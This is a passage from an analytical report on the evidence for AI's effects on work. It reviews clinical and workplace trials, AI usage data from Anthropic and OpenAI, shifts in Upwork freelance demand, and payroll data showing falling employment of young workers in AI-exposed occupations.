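| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Cancers found between screenings matter because they include those that the radiologists missed. The rates in the table correspond to about 82 women screened with AI and 93 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that screening with AI is no worse than the usual method, and it did. In earlier results from the same trial, AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

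The software, Transpara, only reads breast images. It isn't a language model, so the trial provides no evidence about whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude could do the same. The trial shows what AI can do for an expert task common enough that one company can spread the cost of development over many hospitals. Radiologists remained responsible for every scan. The saving came from using fewer second readers, and hospitals could cut costs the same way without replacing a whole job.

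### Old models and short trials

Trials take months to run and often years to publish, so nearly all of this evidence concerns models far behind today's best.

| Trial | When it ran | AI |
|---|---|---|
| US customer support | From late 2020 | GPT-3 |
| Swedish mammography | 2021 to 2022 | Transpara 1.7.0 |
| Consultants | 2023 | GPT-4 |
| Alibaba's suggestion tool | Early 2024 | Qwen |
| Programmers, first study | Early 2025 | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet |
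| Kenyan clinics, randomised trial | Mid-2025 | GPT-4o |

GPT-4o scored less than half as high as GPT-5 on OpenAI's HealthBench. Trials with current models would probably find larger gains. But people might not catch more of the errors, because rare, well-hidden mistakes are harder to spot. Ni and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Dell'Acqua in which workers often put in less effort as their AI tools got better.

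The effect of short trials is harder to predict. Alibaba's workers used the tool more as the four weeks went on, so a longer trial might have found larger gains, or larger losses among the best workers. In the US support study, the gain grew slightly in the second month and then held steady for the rest of the observed period.

Experimenters also tend to set tasks that require no background knowledge. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomised experiment with GPT-4.1, the task supplied all the necessary information and required no industry knowledge. This design makes sense for isolating the effect of education, but it also removes the advantage experienced people get from knowing the context, so it may make novices with AI look closer to experts than they would be at work.

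The objection that participants are volunteers applies mainly to the studies of programmers and law students, because Alibaba and Penda ran their trials among staff doing their normal jobs.

### Where the frontier runs now

Newer models have moved the boundary that the consultants ran into. Mollick, one of the researchers in the consultant study, says in *The Overhang* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 can reliably do weeks of human work when someone guides them properly. He tested Fable 5.2 on several projects in November 2026 and concluded that it is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer.

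In one test, Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, told Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments and designed a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople about park and water projects before bidding opened. Mollick says he would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced the plan. He stopped before the launch, partly because he doubted that the model could manage sales and marketing without a few hours of human help a week.

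In another test, Fable 5.2 built a website from a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with a piece on each of 35 major works. Mollick and other AI models found no major errors. But the first version was accurate and dull, and the next was a childish game. The model also explained the rhythm and wording of poems confidently but left out what Auden had said about them. It fixed each fault within minutes of Mollick pointing it out, but had not caught any of them on its own. Mollick isn't always sure whether such a fault is a weakness of the model, a difference in taste or his own failure to say what he wanted.

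These are one enthusiast's impressions from projects he chose, with no control group. Epoch AI did see similar lapses in judgement when it tried to automate its own work. In 2023, GPT-4 misled consultants with a wrong answer, whereas by Mollick's account Fable 5.2 is more likely to produce something correct that an expert would want to change.

A small gap in an AI system's abilities can mean that people are still needed. *The Shape of AI*, from Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, describes an AI system for reviewing medical research that was more accurate than human reviewers and did twelve years of work in two days. The system couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. These cases accounted for less than 1% of errors, but someone who knew how researchers work had to deal with them.

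If the remaining gaps are in judgement, experts may now gain more from AI than novices do. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports on 20 professionals who thought aloud while analysing data with an agent. Experts broke the plan into parts, steered the agent and questioned its results. Novices pasted in the task and accepted what came back. Expertise affected whether the work was valid and the worker could defend it more than whether it looked complete. The study is small and the researchers didn't assign people to AI at random, so it can't measure how much either group gained. But its findings fit Benzell and Myers's model, in which better automation first narrows the gaps between workers and later widens them.

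The trials that found the largest gains for novices used models that suggested a sentence or a diagnosis, which a newcomer could check against the customer's next reply or a manual. A newcomer would have much more to check in a finished tax plan from an agent. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) reports hearing from executives that a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive, while their companies as a whole have not. Nobody has measured those gains in an experiment. Doing so would require skilled people willing to do half their work without AI, and METR already had trouble finding them in 2025.

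## Data on AI use, freelance demand and employment

Experiments are harder to run when skilled people are reluctant to work without AI, but their work still leaves records. AI companies log what people ask their models to do, freelance sites store every contract, and payroll companies have records of whom employers hire. When someone gives an agent a real contract to review, a bad review can lose her a client, which a failure on a benchmark can't, so her choice is evidence of what she trusts the agent to do.

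Data on AI use and employment are easy to misread. People may discard a model's answers, so the number of requests isn't the number of finished tasks. Employers also cut hiring for reasons unrelated to AI. Most usage data come from the companies that sell the models.

### What Claude's users delegate

The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to the tasks in O*NET. In January, Anthropic (2026) added five measures, which come from Claude answering the same questions about every anonymised conversation in the sample: how complex the task is, what skills it takes, how much autonomy the user gives Claude, whether Claude succeeds, and whether the conversation is for work, education or personal use. The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) also labels what each conversation produced and separates ordinary chats and sessions with the Cowork agent from requests that companies' own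 software sends to Claude.

The success measure is the weakest of the five because Claude is assessing its own work. The automated judge for the Remote Labor Index was far too generous, even though it could open the finished files. A transcript ends when the user leaves, before anyone knows whether, for example, a client signed the contract.

The index also separates delegation, where the user hands over the task, from collaboration, where the user and Claude work on it together. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the occupations with the most delegation each account for 0.73% of Claude conversations on average, compared with 0.05% for those with the least. People therefore tend to delegate most in the occupations where they use Claude most, perhaps because Claude is reliable there or because mistakes there do little harm.

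It is harder to tell whether use is spreading to niche tasks. In an early edition of its index, Anthropic found that AI was following the pattern of older technologies, with adoption concentrated in a small number of tasks. But the index includes only tasks that receive a minimum number of requests, so it leaves out the rarest ones however well Claude does them. Broad categories also hide niche tasks. In October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) released usage data sorted into 165 work activities. One of these, "analyzing business data", would include both a valuation of a family firm and a shop's weekly sales report.

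### Businesses turn to stronger models

The models people choose are a better test of whether they bring AI harder work. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), by Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar, examines how customers on OpenAI's two business plans use its large reasoning models. Between 20 April and 22 November 2026, weekly requests to these models rose 3.5-fold per active user, while all requests rose 1.4-fold, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). Their share of requests therefore grew about 2.5-fold.

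Technical staff used these models most, but the differences between departments may be modest. The share of messages sent to these models was only 1.18 times as high for the average user in a research department as for the average business user. This is some evidence that demand for the strongest models extends beyond programmers. It doesn't show that the extra requests succeeded, since retrying after a bad answer also adds requests.

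Mokski and Sarkar also compared use with benchmark scores. Departments tended to shift faster to frontier models if GPT-5.6 brought larger GDPval gains on their kind of work. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, so differences in benchmark gains account for roughly 12% of the variation in usage growth. With so few departments, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 15% of the time. On these figures, benchmarks wouldn't help much in forecasting use, although OpenAI suggests they may help.

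### Borrowing other people's jobs

OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) classed 61.5% of more than 800,000 ChatGPT messages from US users as generic work that appears in many jobs, such as writing, summarising and scheduling. The other 38.5% involved work specific to a particular occupation, and in 43.5% of those messages the occupation was not the user's own.

| Workers | Share of occupation-specific messages about another occupation's tasks |
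|---|---|
| Customer experience | 77% |
| Designers | 75% |
| Human resources | 69% |
| Legal | 56% |
| Marketing | 53% |

About 35% of all designers' ChatGPT messages concerned work that belongs to other occupations, which implies that only about 12% concerned design. Design tasks also made up just 1.7% of messages from workers in other fields. Clients may have made their logos with other tools, but these messages suggest that ChatGPT helps designers with tasks such as accounting and copywriting more than it competes with them on design.

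When a lawyer asks ChatGPT why her website is down, the task is rare for her but common for an engineer. The customer support workers whose tool helped with unfamiliar problems were in a similar position. Most crossover therefore shows AI giving people common expertise they lack. This fits the narrow claim's account of what models learn from, but it also takes work away from the specialists.

OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), a follow-up to the July study, shows that some workers who try AI for an outside task keep using it. According to ifeng's *OpenAI最新研究* (2026), workers who had used AI for a particular outside task in one month used it for that task the next month 23.6% of the time, compared with 8.4% for similar workers who hadn't. Repeat use is a better sign of success than a single request, but it also depends on how often the need recurs, since someone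 who used AI to review a lease may be satisfied with the result and have no second lease to review.

Among about 6,200 workers, outside tasks they had tried before rose from 13.1% of their AI work in April to 25.9% in July. Part of that rise comes from how the share is measured. The list of tasks someone has tried can only grow, so the share would probably rise even if habits stayed the same.

Users are also giving AI longer tasks. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work. Active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task estimated to take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. This undermines the claim that people trust AI only with small tasks, although the figure includes requests that failed.

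The amount of text a model writes is an even worse measure of work done. In June 2026 the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many output tokens as in November 2025. This doesn't mean that employees in legal roles did 13 times as much legal work, since agents also write drafts, plans and failed attempts.

All these figures describe the customers of one company. Surveys can reach people who use other models or none. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Monroe, 2026) describes one such survey, which is nationally representative.

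### Smaller jobs disappear from Upwork

Spending on freelancers can respond to AI sooner than employment does. A company that needs fewer posters seldom dismisses a designer at once, but a client who can make a poster with AI doesn't order one from a freelancer.

Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) collects figures on Upwork, the site where Mazeika and colleagues recruited most of their freelancers. Upwork's managers said in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. The data company Vollna counted more than 2.2 million postings from 2025 and found declines in 11 of 12 categories.

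| Upwork work | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Writing postings | 2025 | −32% |
| IT and networking postings | 2025 | −27% |
| Translation postings | 2025 | −20% |
| All postings | First half of 2026 | −19.1% |
| Entry-level postings | First half of 2026 | −29.3% |
| Generative AI and creative production contracts | First quarter of 2026 | +90% |

AI is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because nearly every category shrank, and a weak market or a rival site would also reduce postings in most categories. The larger fall in entry-level work is stronger evidence that AI contributed. So is the small size of the contracts that Upwork's managers singled out, since clients can now attempt cheap jobs themselves, such as translating an ordinary document or touching up a web page.

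The number of generative AI and creative contracts rose 90%, but average earnings per contract fell 13%, so total earnings rose by about 65%.

In November 2026, OpenAI and Upwork published their own joint study of the freelance market. Both have a stake in the results because OpenAI sells the AI and Upwork takes a cut of the contracts. They report shifting demand for services and larger budgets for AI-related projects. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the figures, which compare postings in the same line of work and the same month.

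| AI-related projects compared with others | Difference |
|---|---|
| Budget of fixed-price projects | About 52% higher |
| Midpoint of the posted hourly rate | 1.5% higher |
| Hours worked in the first 90 days of hourly contracts | About 41% more |

The budgets are larger mainly because the projects are larger, since hourly pay is almost the same. The comparison doesn't show that AI made any project bigger, because a client planning a large software system may be more likely to mention AI than one who wants a web page fixed.

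### Does experience still win freelance contracts?

Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA tracked 49,610 Upwork freelancers across 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell by about 7% in the work most exposed to language models. In the same categories, a freelancer's profile, education, job history and ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the posted hourly rate became more useful. Demand also moved towards cheaper freelancers.

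The UCLA Anderson Review interprets this as AI making workers more interchangeable, because a less experienced freelancer with AI can produce nearly what a skilled one does. Autor and Thompson's account predicts the same when a machine takes over the expert part of a job. Two other explanations are possible. AI can write anyone a polished profile, so clients may learn less from profiles even if skill still matters, although AI can't fake years of ratings as easily. Competition may also have grown. An Upwork (2026) survey of 2,400 skilled US knowledge workers found that the share who freelance had risen from 28% to 38% in one year. The jump is surprisingly large and Upwork benefits from reporting it, but more freelancers competing for fewer postings would give cheaper ones an advantage even without AI.

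Older research shows a similar pattern. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* found that freelancers in work exposed to AI lost about 2% of their contracts and 5% of their earnings after the new tools arrived, and that experienced, higher-priced freelancers lost more. The Oxford Internet Institute reports that demand shifts away from experts where AI can replace a skill, and may shift towards them where AI complements it.

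This is evidence against the narrow claim, which implies that experienced people should gain. Entry-level postings fell fastest, however, which gives the claim some support. The two findings are compatible, because clients who can do small jobs themselves post fewer of them and pay less for experience on the rest. Siddiq and Zhang's data end in March 2026, when even the best agents could complete only a small fraction of the Remote Labor Index. The losses so far therefore mostly reflect clients and cheaper freelancers working with AI, rather than agents delivering whole projects.

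### Fewer jobs for 22-year-olds

Brynjolfsson and colleagues study employees instead of freelancers, using records on 3.5 to 5 million workers a month from ADP, which runs payrolls for US companies. They rank occupations by how exposed their tasks are to language models, as rated by GPT-4, and divide them into five groups. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the most exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three.

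Older workers show no such gap. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the data contain no sign of mass job losses. The gap for young workers was 15% in July 2025 and has widened since. It comes from hiring, because young people in exposed jobs didn't become more likely to leave or lose them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues combined the payroll data with the Anthropic Economic Index and found that young workers' employment fell most in occupations where users delegate tasks to Claude. Where users mostly collaborate with it, employment was flat or rising, and workers over 40 did slightly better.

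Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which textbooks and written procedures can teach, and complements tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice. Recent graduates have mostly codified knowledge. To check their explanation, they scored each occupation's codified knowledge mainly by the formal education it requires, and its tacit knowledge mainly by the experience and on-the-job training it requires. Employers hired fewer young people in occupations high in codified knowledge, and employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations high in tacit knowledge.

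The first of these patterns is no longer significant after controlling for the share of graduates in an occupation. The second remains, but "tacit knowledge" may be the wrong name for what protects experienced workers. Years in a job also teach people unwritten facts about clients and suppliers, and a measure based on required experience can't separate knowledge of these facts from skill. This matters for forecasts because models can learn some of the skill from examples, but not the facts.

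Base pay hardly moved in any age group. Under Autor and Thompson's theory, pay should rise or fall depending on which tasks AI takes over. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these effects may cancel out or that wages adjust slowly. Their data also leave out bonuses and shares, which make up much of the pay in the jobs most exposed to AI.

### Interest rates, remote work and other suspects

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap, which could have other causes. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. Remote work makes beginners harder to train. During the pandemic, pupils lost schooling and technology firms hired too many people. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind their employment in the least exposed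 fifth, after controlling for some of these factors. It covers a slightly different set of firms from the 19% figure.

| Controlling for | Gap, in percentage points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | ±7 |
| Exposure to interest rates | 17.8 | ±8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | ±9 |
| Share of graduates | 9.1 | ±10 |
| All three | 8.0 | ±11 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap by this measure, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. Remote work explains a little of the gap, though other researchers who used online profiles and job advertisements instead of payrolls found that it explains much more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found slower growth in AI-exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, which is evidence against the remote-work explanation.

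The pandemic boom explains only part of the decline. Relative to the least exposed occupations, the most exposed ones gained about 13 points up to mid-2020 and have since lost about 30, which puts them about 17 points below their level in 2018 and 2019. They had returned to that level by November 2022, and a correction from the boom should have stopped near there.

Education is the hardest factor to deal with because controlling for it halves the gap. If AI replaces what colleges teach, this control removes part of AI's effect, and the larger figure is closer to the truth. If graduates' prospects worsened for some other reason, the smaller figure is closer. In occupations where less than 30% of workers have a degree, the most exposed jobs still shrank while the least exposed ones grew, so poor schooling among graduates can't fully explain the gap.

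A more basic doubt is whether the payroll sample is representative. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs grew by 13.2 points in the payroll data but by only 2.2 points in a national survey, where it may not have grown at all. ADP's customers are larger than average, and the main sample follows only firms that existed throughout, so it misses people hired by start-ups. However, US government administrative records show a pattern by age and industry consistent with the payroll data. The Stanford policy institute SIEPR also cites other studies that found weaker hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022.

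Comparing firms that adopt AI with similar firms that don't would separate the effect of AI from the other causes more directly. The comparison would still be imperfect because firms choose whether to adopt. A firm may also stop hiring juniors because it expects better AI next year, and it would then look like a non-adopter that had cut jobs for some other reason.

The gap, like a fall in junior pay, doesn't settle the dispute between the narrow and wide claims, but it is relevant to where future experts will come from. A tax firm that hires no trainees in 2026 will have no adviser from that year's intake with ten years' experience in 2036, unless it recruits one trained by another firm.

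### Why productivity lags behind the benchmarks

The best score on GDPval rose from 48% to 85% within about a year, and no measure of the whole economy has changed nearly as fast. Simple arithmetic explains some of the difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that close to 50% of US workers use AI. If those workers use it for a fifth of their hours and save 15% of that time, the economy saves 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.15, or 1.5%, of its working hours. Spread over three years, that is about 0.5% a year, which is hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations in productivity.

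*Agents' Last Exam* attributes the gap between benchmark gains and economic effects to the benchmarks, which seldom test sustained work on valuable projects. The weak link between GDPval gains and usage growth fits this explanation. But benchmarks can't be the only cause, because measured gains at work would then be small too, and the customer support trial found a 15% gain with a model far weaker than today's.

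Another explanation is that gains on individual tasks don't fully carry over to the firm. Faster drafting achieves little if the same partner still has to check every draft. Jones and Tonetti apply this weak-link idea to the whole economy. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) adds that customers may want to deal with a person and institutions may need someone to hold accountable, even where AI can do much of the work. On this view, gains will stay small as long as those steps need people, however good the models become.

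The more optimistic explanation is delay, since firms tend to adopt a technology for a few tasks before they reorganise around it. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Smith, 2026) reports that two-thirds of Texas firms surveyed in May 2026 used AI, up from 40% two years earlier. Many of them have had little time to change how they work, and the agents that can complete two in five freelance projects appeared only in November. If delay is the main cause, firms that adopted early should pull further ahead each year, whereas their lead should level off if the main cause is checking and accountability. Mollick's report that a few teams sped up enormously while their companies did not is compatible with both explanations.

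Statistics may also miss some of the gains. Suppose a couple makes their wedding invitations with ChatGPT instead of paying a designer $200. They still have invitations, but recorded GDP is $200 lower unless they spend the money on something else. If a company saves money this way, the gain does appear in the statistics, because the company produces the same output at a lower cost.

Improvements in quality are even harder to record. If the family firm's adviser lets a model do the valuations and spends the hours she saves with the founder, she may learn about the son-in-law and write a much better plan. Her measured productivity doesn't change, because she works the same hours and charges the same fee.
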